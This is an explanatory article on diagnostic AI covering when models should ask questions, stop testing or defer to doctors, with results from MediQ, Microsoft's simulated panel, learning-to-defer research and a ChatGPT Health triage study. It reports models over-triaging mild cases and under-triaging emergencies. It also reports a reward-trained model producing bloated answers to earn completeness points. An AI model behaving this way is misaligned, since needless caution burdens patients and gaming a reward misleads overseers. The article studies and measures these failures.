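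Researchers check such a rule by fixing it in advance and applying it to patients whose data weren't used to develop it. Suppose 17 of 100 accepted diagnoses are wrong. If the true error rate were 25%, there would be 17 or fewer errors only about 4% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. A similar calculation checks that the system doesn't keep its error rate down by passing nearly every patient to a doctor. Neither check requires the estimates of error to be accurate.

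When the language model decided when to stop testing, it ran 1.53 tests per patient and 30.8% of its diagnoses were wrong. With the new rule, the system ran 0.68 tests per patient and diagnosed 78.8% of patients, with an error rate of 16.9%. Some of the improvement comes from leaving the other fifth of patients to doctors. Wu and Rus call the results exploratory because they had already seen these patients' diagnoses while developing the method, and the rule met its targets in only 6 of 20 further splits of the development data.

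The experiment also showed that extra test results can make a model less accurate. The model was wrong in 28.3% of cases when it had only the patient's history and in 34.3% when it also had every available test result. Extra information can't make an ideal Bayesian reasoner less accurate on average, so this model probably handled the additional results badly.

### Teaching language models to ask

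*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into simulated consultations. A language model received the answer options and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It could then question a second model that had the full record. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Information available to GPT-3.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and complaint | 45.6% |
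| The same, with the option to ask questions | 42.2% |
| The same, with a confidence check before each turn | 50.2% |
| Full record | 55.8% |

The models never asked questions unless the researchers gave them the option. Even then, they asked none in most cases, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% relative to answering straight away. This was partly because the models repeated questions and asked about things the record didn't contain. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, GPT-3.5 did 2.3 percentage points better than it had without asking. The replies had contained useful facts, but the model couldn't use them well as a dialogue.

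Before each turn, the model wrote out its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times and asked another question if the average rating was too low. This check closed about half the performance gap between having only the opening facts and having the full record. The researchers tried several confidence cut-offs and reported the best, so the gain may be somewhat exaggerated. Writing out the reasons also improved the questions. In one case, the model wrote that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine.

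These models are old, and newer ones, such as the agent in Vera Zúñiga's simulation, ask much better questions. Developers can also train models to ask. *ALFA* (2025) trains the part of the system that writes the questions and tests it on MediQ. An unchanged model decides when to stop and what to answer, so any difference in accuracy comes from the quality of the questions. *CDPR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to choose medical examinations with their prices in mind. It had the best average accuracy and the lowest average cost of the systems compared. However, a larger model that tended to order more tests beat it on the hardest set of cases, by 34.2% to 30.1%. Models trained on medical exam questions didn't necessarily do well at this task, which suggests that choosing an examination is a different skill from answering questions about its result.

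### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a harder test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI system specifically requests. Each visit costs $300, and each test costs what a large American health system charges for it.

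The Gatekeeper invents plausible results for tests that the original article didn't mention. At first it answered "not available", but this showed which tests the real doctors hadn't considered worth running. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

The researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, in which a single language model plays five doctors who debate each step:

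- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
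- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis. The 2025 preprint reports these results, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model:

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
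| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, a single panel reduced costs by a statistically significant amount, but its gain in accuracy over the unassisted model was not significant. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, spent $3,431 on tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

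The comparison with physicians was much less fair. The 21 doctors were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, and the researchers did not let them look anything up, partly because the published answers were online. Even so, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

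In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, doctors could use reference materials. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), they got 36.1% of the journal cases right, while the panel, now running on GPT-5, got 83.2%, or 2.3 times as many. The study also added 325 ordinary emergency admissions, on which the panel scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

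Most of the panel's accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases at about $8,400 each. The panel added roughly four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case, but did not significantly improve accuracy on the emergency cases. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Newer models can still benefit from the panel. On the journal cases, GPT-5.5 scored 72% alone and almost 87% with the panel, according to Inc. Russia. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% either way.

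Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in somebody who doesn't have one. The costs also leave out pain, delay and the risks of the tests. The score is the share of correct diagnoses, so it doesn't reward the panel for investigating a dangerous possibility more thoroughly than a harmless one, which a doctor weighing expected losses would do.

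Some later systems address parts of this. *GraphDx* (2026) divides the value of a test by a figure that grows with both its price and its invasiveness. This accounts for some of the burden on the patient, but because it divides by this figure instead of subtracting it, a cheap question that reveals little can outrank an expensive test that would prevent a serious mistake. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) argues that doctors can't easily audit a system that may request anything in free text, so it restricts the choice to a fixed set of information sources. This makes its decisions easier to inspect, but it can't ask about hand sanitizer unless the designers provided for that question.

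*CDPR* casts some doubt on simulated panels in general. In its experiments, training a single model worked better than having several models deliberate, because each round of discussion tended to produce requests for more tests to confirm the diagnosis. Microsoft's panel includes a member assigned to resist such requests, which may explain why it saved money.

### Grading requests for context

A chatbot's reply to a patient may combine a question with advice, so counting correct diagnoses doesn't capture its quality. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. One of its seven themes, context seeking, covers conversations where the chatbot should ask for important missing information. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and another language model checks which criteria the reply meets.

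Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, use the same kind of scoring for hospital patients. The score is the total points for the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total positive points available, with a minimum of 0. For example, the criteria for a message about chest pain might award 8 points for asking about sweating or breathlessness and 6 for saying when to call an ambulance, and deduct 7 for calling the pain harmless. A reply that only asks about sweating would score 8/14, or 57%. If it also called the pain harmless, it would score (8 − 7)/14, or 7%.

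HealthBench rewards a model for asking the question a physician would ask. But the conversation ends with the graded reply, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would understand the patient's answer, and MediQ found models failing at that step. A model can also earn points for a long list of questions without losing any for taking up the patient's time, unless a criterion penalizes it.

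The experiment by Nagar and colleagues gives some reason to worry that lists of questions will get too long. They trained a model using rewards based on criteria from a language model that can see what later happened to the patient. The trained model has only 8 billion parameters but scored 84.9%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Its answers were also nearly three times as long, at about 8,300 characters, which the researchers attribute to rewards for completeness. The model was answering questions about hospital records rather than asking patients anything, but rewarding a complete list of questions could easily have the same effect.

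### When members of the public supply the facts

The simulated patients in these tests answer accurately and never get impatient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the experiment that Sivanathan and colleagues cited. They gave adults in the UK written scenarios, from a set of ten, describing an illness at home, and asked what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

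The table shows how often someone named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using the models. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

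Communication between participants and the models failed in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. One participant seems to have withheld facts on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

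The models also misread what people told them. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail.

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points when the models went from working alone to talking with participants, then by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7%, so participants weren't good at picking out the correct suggestions. Better questions from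 the model might recover much of the first loss, but reducing the second also requires clearer advice.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that diagnosing from an incomplete, disorganised account is a skill doctors use every day, but that models have mostly been tested on accounts a doctor has already organised. The study supports his argument for ordinary chatbots from 2024. It can't show how well a system designed to question people would do with real patients, because it didn't test one and its participants worked from a written scenario rather than their own symptoms.

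Bean and colleagues' experiment shows that simulated patients are a poor substitute for people. When they repeated it with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and their scores didn't indicate which scenarios real people would find difficult. Good results on MediQ or Microsoft's benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will work well for the public. This matters less for tools used by doctors, who know which facts to report.

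Tests with real patients have started. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel, a Boston medical centre, tried Google's diagnostic system AMIE in urgent-care visits while doctors watched live, and published the study in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Microsoft plans to test its panel at the same centre, UA.News reports. Patients who agree will use it alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

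## When a system declines to decide and hands the case to a person

A system can defer a case to a person when it still can't give a reliable answer after asking its questions, or when the missing facts can't be obtained. Research on software that can decline to answer goes back to work by Chow in 1957, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026).

### The reject option

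The simplest rule, called the reject option, puts a price on declining. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a deferral cost *d*, a fraction of an error. If the leading hypothesis has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer only when

1 − *p* ≤ *d*, that is, *p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

With *d* = 0.2, the threshold for answering is 80%. The sweating patient's leading hypothesis, a strained muscle, has a probability of 53.3%. Answering would carry an average loss of 0.467 and deferring carries a loss of 0.2, so the system defers. If *d* is high enough, the system never defers. With three hypotheses, the leading one always has a probability of at least one third, so this happens when *d* is above two thirds.

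This rule treats all wrong diagnoses as equally bad, so it can miss a heart attack that is unlikely but still probable enough for referral. A confidence threshold for when to stop asking questions has the same flaw. A better rule is to defer when the loss from deferring is smaller than the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a doctor's review has a loss of 0.3 on the scale where an unneeded referral has a loss of 1 and a missed heart attack has a loss of 19. When the probability of a heart attack is between about 1.6% and 70%, referring the patient and sending them home both have an expected loss above 0.3, so the system should defer. This resembles Pauker and Kassirer's two testing thresholds, with a doctor's review in place of the test.

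### Coverage and error

Raising the threshold for answering means a system gives fewer wrong answers, but also fewer answers overall. Researchers call the share of cases that a system answers its coverage. In this invented example, a system is used for 100 patients, and *d* is again 0.2.

| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Total cost of errors and deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
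| None | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| 60% | 80 | 11 (13.8%) | 11 + 20 × 0.2 = 15 |
| 80% | 60 | 5 (8.3%) | 5 + 40 × 0.2 = 13 |
| 90% | 40 | 2 (5%) | 2 + 60 × 0.2 = 14 |

A plot of the error rate against the coverage shows every trade-off possible with this system. The total cost is lowest at 80%, as the formula predicts.

The curve depends only on how well the confidence figures rank the answers. If wrong answers had the same confidence figures as right ones, the error rate would stay at 20% wherever the developers set the bar. Calibration matters when the developers choose a point on the curve. An overconfident system may rank its answers well, but a bar of 80% would let through answers that are right less than 80% of the time.

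A low error rate among the answered cases also doesn't show that patients are better off overall. With the bar at 80%, the system defers 40 cases, 15 of which it would have got wrong. The benefit depends on how well the doctor handles those 40.

### Learning to defer

The reject option applies the same penalty to every deferral, although a doctor may be excellent at one kind of case and poor at another. In learning to defer, the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right about each case. The best rule for minimising errors, as Mou and colleagues state it, is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's leading answer. Under this rule, the system keeps a case it is only 53.3% sure of if the doctor would be right half the time, but defers on one it is 85% sure of if the doctor would be right 95% of the time.

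*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for consulting each expert. The system chooses the expert with the lowest sum of fee and expected error. A fixed *d* is the special case in which this sum is constant. If the fee is 0.05 and a doctor is wrong 15% of the time, *d* = 0.2.

Developers train such a system on past cases for which they have both the true diagnosis and the person's own. The model learns a score for each diagnosis and one more for "defer", and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Training can't easily minimise the number of errors directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves that number unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore proposed a smooth substitute. For each past case, the loss is

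−log(share of the true diagnosis) − *c* × log(share of "defer"),

where *c* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The average loss is lowest when each diagnosis has a share proportional to its probability, and "defer" has a share proportional to the chance that the person is right. If a doctor has a 75% chance of diagnosing the sweating patient correctly, the proportions are 53.3 to 26.7 to 20 to 75. The shares are then 30.5% for strain, 15.2% for reflux, 11.4% for a heart attack and 42.9% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the system passes the case on, which is what the rule requires.

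### When the person changes, tires or gets only the hard cases

Standard methods treat the person's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A system trained on their average accuracy would defer to them too little early in the morning and too much late in the morning.

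Mou and colleagues' own system keeps a running record of whether the person's recent answers were correct. It was more accurate than the standard method on three tasks, including reading chest X-rays, although the people in these experiments were simulated. The system learns about the person's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring after a few mistakes, it gets no evidence that the person has recovered. In medicine, the correct answer may also take weeks to emerge, though the researchers did test their method with late, wrong and missing feedback.

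Deferring too many cases to a person can make that person less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. In their model, each deferred case adds to the person's workload. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls. One example curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Deferring a case in the morning for a small gain in accuracy can therefore lead to a larger loss in the afternoon, so the system has to plan the whole session instead of judging each case separately. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to do this, with upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, in tests with simulated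 people.

Third, a good deferral rule sends the person mostly difficult cases. In the example with 100 patients, a doctor who would be right about 90 of them might make 8 of the 10 mistakes among the 40 deferred cases. The doctor would then be right about only 80% of the deferred cases, so a rule based on the overall 90% would defer too often. Learning to defer can allow for this if the training data contain enough hard cases with the doctor's own answers. But answers from sessions with an ordinary mix of cases don't show how well the doctor would do with hard ones all day. Zhang and colleagues' simulation can't show this either, because the simulated person's error rate depends only on workload, not on how difficult the image is. A doctor who sees the system's tentative diagnosis may also be inclined to accept it, a tendency known as automation bias.

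### Whether language models abstain when they should

These rules need a probability for each hypothesis. When a language model answers in prose, the decision to abstain is usually left to the model, and *ClinDet-Bench* showed that models often reach a conclusion on too little data.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with about 2,000 medical exam questions. They prepared four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative clue, and one with both changes. They measured a model's uncertainty by the length of its conformal prediction list. Offering the option to abstain generally increased uncertainty much more than removing the clue did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less.

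Human annotators then reviewed 49 of the questions that lacked a clue but included an option to abstain. They judged whether a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests instead of answering. The table compares their judgments with the Qwen models' choices.

| | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention appropriate | 5 | 33 |
| Abstention unnecessary | 2 | 9 |

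The model abstained seven times, and five of those abstentions were appropriate, giving a precision of 71.43%. Abstaining was appropriate in 38 cases, so its recall was 13.16%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

The second conclusion is well supported for these models, but the first isn't. Abstention was appropriate for 38 of the 49 questions, so a model that abstained at random would have had a precision of about 78%. The Qwen models abstained on 13% of those 38 questions and 18% of the other 11. There is no sign that they abstained on the right questions, but seven abstentions are too few to support a stronger conclusion. The models were told that one option was correct and to "make your best effort", which may have contributed to the low recall.

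Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) went beyond exam questions in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets, including questions with no known answer, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Among the 20 leading models they tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, where that training concentrates. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation, finding that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often don't abstain when it can't. This fits the earlier argument that training rewards guessing. All these models date from 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

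### Deciding, asking or deferring

The annotators' instructions grouped deferring with asking for more information, but the two lead to different next steps. Yang and Wu (2026) separated them in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. They created 200 evidence states by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence for each of 50 synthetic patients. In each state, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for another fact or defer to a clinician. They didn't tell it how much evidence remained. If it asked, it could choose one of the hidden facts and then had to give a diagnosis or defer.

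| First action | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 18.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65.0% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Defer | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ask when nothing was left to reveal | 50% | 6% | 2% |

The last row covers only the 50 states with complete evidence. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Replacing one of these models with another could therefore sharply change the workload of a hospital's doctors, even with the same patients. The models ran with different reasoning settings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

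Requesting more information when the record had none left may be reasonable, since the model had no way to detect that the record was exhausted, and a real doctor might still order a test that the dataset doesn't include. But Qwen did this far more often than the other two models on identical evidence, so at least one of the three must have badly misjudged when the evidence was sufficient.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 states, they compared the fact Qwen chose with one drawn at random from the same hidden facts. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis in 67.6% of states after its own choice and 57.1% after the random one, a borderline statistically significant difference. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of states after its own choice and 38.1% after the random one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 81 states where the two facts differed,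 Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. A single fact often can't settle a diagnosis, so the test may understate the value of good questions.

Finally, they gave Qwen the same states with only two options, to decide or to abstain.

| | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses given | 137 | 108 |
| Correct | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong | 32 | 30 |
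| Share of diagnoses that were wrong | 23.4% | 27.8% |

With three options, Qwen gave fewer diagnoses, and a larger share of them were wrong. It avoided 14 of its 32 earlier mistakes, but it also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses and made at least 12 new mistakes. With complete evidence, its wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but in half of the complete-evidence states its output was a request for a fact that didn't exist, rather than a diagnosis or a deferral.

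The dataset contains the true diagnoses but not the right action for each state, so the study can't show whether GPT's 51 deferrals were wiser than Gemini's 3.

### A system that needs a doctor's approval

A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgment by requiring it to defer every case. Google did this with a version of its diagnostic chatbot AMIE, which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call g-AMIE. It works as follows:

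1. The chatbot interviews the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. It then summarises what it has heard and invites corrections.
2. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for this patient, the program rewrites it.
3. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
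4. A doctor reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The doctor doesn't need to be present during the interview, and the patient receives no individual advice until the doctor approves it.

The researchers tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. Experienced doctors reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and other doctors rated the results.

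| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

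The comparison favours the software. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and these doctors had no training in it. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company, warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in practice. A language model also graded the results in the diagnosis row.

In the trial, the reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent raters judged that the doctor had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Under the rule for learning to defer, the system should have made the diagnosis without handing it to a doctor. But many edits added a warning, called for more urgent care or removed something the patient had never said, and the ratings may not have captured the value of those changes. The doctors also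 had no specific training for the task.

Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, though the consultation time comes from an earlier, separate experiment. Reviewers took slightly longer over g-AMIE's notes than over the human interviewers' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. In interviews afterwards, the reviewers described the work as demanding. A doctor who reviews such notes all day could tire in the way Zhang and colleagues model.

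*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel. The chatbot told patients about possible diagnoses before their appointment, while a doctor watched the conversation live and could stop it. None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for stopping, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. The supervising doctors spoke up three times, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care.

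AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases with a completed appointment, and ranked it first in 55. The system sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read either one before the appointment. Patients in this trial had already seen the list by then, whereas under g-AMIE's design an unread note would have delayed the patient's advice.

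## How systems recommend caution

A system can advise caution with or without deferring the case. This advice takes five main forms, and each has a drawback when the caution is unnecessary.

| Form | Example | What the person has to do | Cost when unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | "Go to the emergency department now" | Travel to hospital at once | Hours of waiting, the price of the visit, and a place in the queue that someone else needed |
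| Watchful waiting | "Rest, and have another heart tracing on Thursday" | Hold off treatment and check again at a set time | Days of worry and a second appointment |
| Conditional advice | "If the pain spreads to your arm, call an ambulance" | Remember the signs, notice them and act | Some anxiety, and a false alarm if a harmless condition produces the sign |
| Interrupting alert | A pop-up tells the doctor that nobody has recorded a pulse | Stop, read and respond | Time, and less attention for the next alert |
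| General disclaimer | "This is not medical advice" | Nothing specific | A few seconds of reading |

A cautious recommendation can mean watchful waiting, to avoid unnecessary treatment, or urgent referral, to avoid missing a disease. If a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, waiting is dangerous. A developer who wants a "more cautious" system therefore has to decide which error to avoid.

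### Referral when a harmless cause is most likely

In the original chest-pain example, a missed heart attack was considered 19 times as bad as an unneeded referral, so referral was justified whenever the chance of a heart attack was above 5%. A patient with a 10% chance would be referred, although nine in ten such patients have something harmless. For patients just above the threshold, the policy would still be correct even though almost 19 in 20 referrals would be unneeded.

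Conditional advice can change the threshold for referral. Suppose half of the heart-attack patients who go home develop the sign they were told about and return in time to do as well as if the doctor had referred them at once. Suppose 5% of the patients without a heart attack who go home also develop the sign and make an unneeded trip. For a patient with a 4% chance of a heart attack, the expected losses are 0.96 for referral, 0.76 for going home without advice and 0.43 for going home with it. At 10%, they are 0.90 for referral and just under 1.00 for going home with the advice, so the doctor should still refer. The expected losses of these two options are equal at about 9%, which becomes the new threshold.

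If only half of the patients who develop the sign act on the advice, the threshold falls back to 6.4%. The advice helps only if patients remember the sign, recognise it and are willing to return.

Chatbots often give incomplete safety-netting, the term doctors use for advice on when and how to seek further help. *Large language models for late-life depression* graded this advice in 60 answers from each of three chatbots. It was complete in 73.3% of ChatGPT's answers, 63.3% of Gemini's and 50.0% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

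### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it between 9 and 11 January. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs.

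The researchers sent ChatGPT Health each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions and received 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the correct level using clinical guidelines. The table covers the half of the vignettes for which the doctors accepted only one level.

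| Correct level | Responses | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

More caution would have caught more emergencies but sent even more people with sore throats to a doctor, so no single change of threshold would fix both kinds of error in this table. Some of the pattern comes from the scale, because a system can only err by rating the mildest cases too urgent and emergencies not urgent enough.

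The over-triage was fairly minor, mostly by one level to a routine appointment, and ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to an emergency department. It was also much more common when information was missing. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the mildest cases when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it included findings. A doctor who can't examine someone would also lean towards an appointment, though not in 95% of cases where guidelines recommend staying at home.

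The 51.6% figure for emergencies rests on four vignettes covering just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 15 of 16 responses without findings and 13 of 16 with them. It under-triaged ketoacidosis in none of the responses without findings and 5 of 16 with them. It often identified the danger in its explanations and then played it down. In the asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

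The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and bacterial meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding those to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Both rates depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how many real emergencies the product misses. The results do suggest a specific weakness with emergencies that are dangerous because they are likely to get worse.

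When the doctors had accepted either of the two most urgent levels, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time. The study counted those answers as correct. But if a missed emergency is much worse than an unneeded trip, as in the chest-pain example, a system that is unsure between the two levels should usually choose the emergency department.

### When other people play down the symptoms

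Mentioning that family or friends had minimised the symptoms clearly affected the recommendation only in vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the recommendation shifted from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it (odds ratio 11.7, adjusted for vignette).

Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) misreads this as ChatGPT Health being almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. The ratio is for the odds of a shift in either direction. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. After a minimising remark, 30 of the 32 shifted recommendations were still at an acceptable level. Among the urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.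 The remarks therefore made borderline recommendations less stable, but there is little evidence that they made the recommendations less safe.

### An alert that appeared unpredictably

ChatGPT Health can also show patients an interrupting alert, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested the banner with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each and 16 conditions. It appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

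Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts only weakly support that claim. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) in the three scenarios the researchers classed as most dangerous and in 25 of 128 (20%) in the other four. The inconsistency is well established, though, and is serious in itself, because nobody can rely on an alert that disappears when a patient mentions a blood test.

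### OpenAI's response and the replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in practice. According to Advisory Board's summary, OpenAI argues that people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and add context instead of relying on a single reply.

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to answer with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. When one of the journal's reviewers asked whether they had tried other wordings or open-ended answers, they replied that they had not, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real patients would supply less complete information, so real performance was unlikely to be better. That is plausible but untested, and a chatbot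 that can ask questions could recover some of the missing facts.

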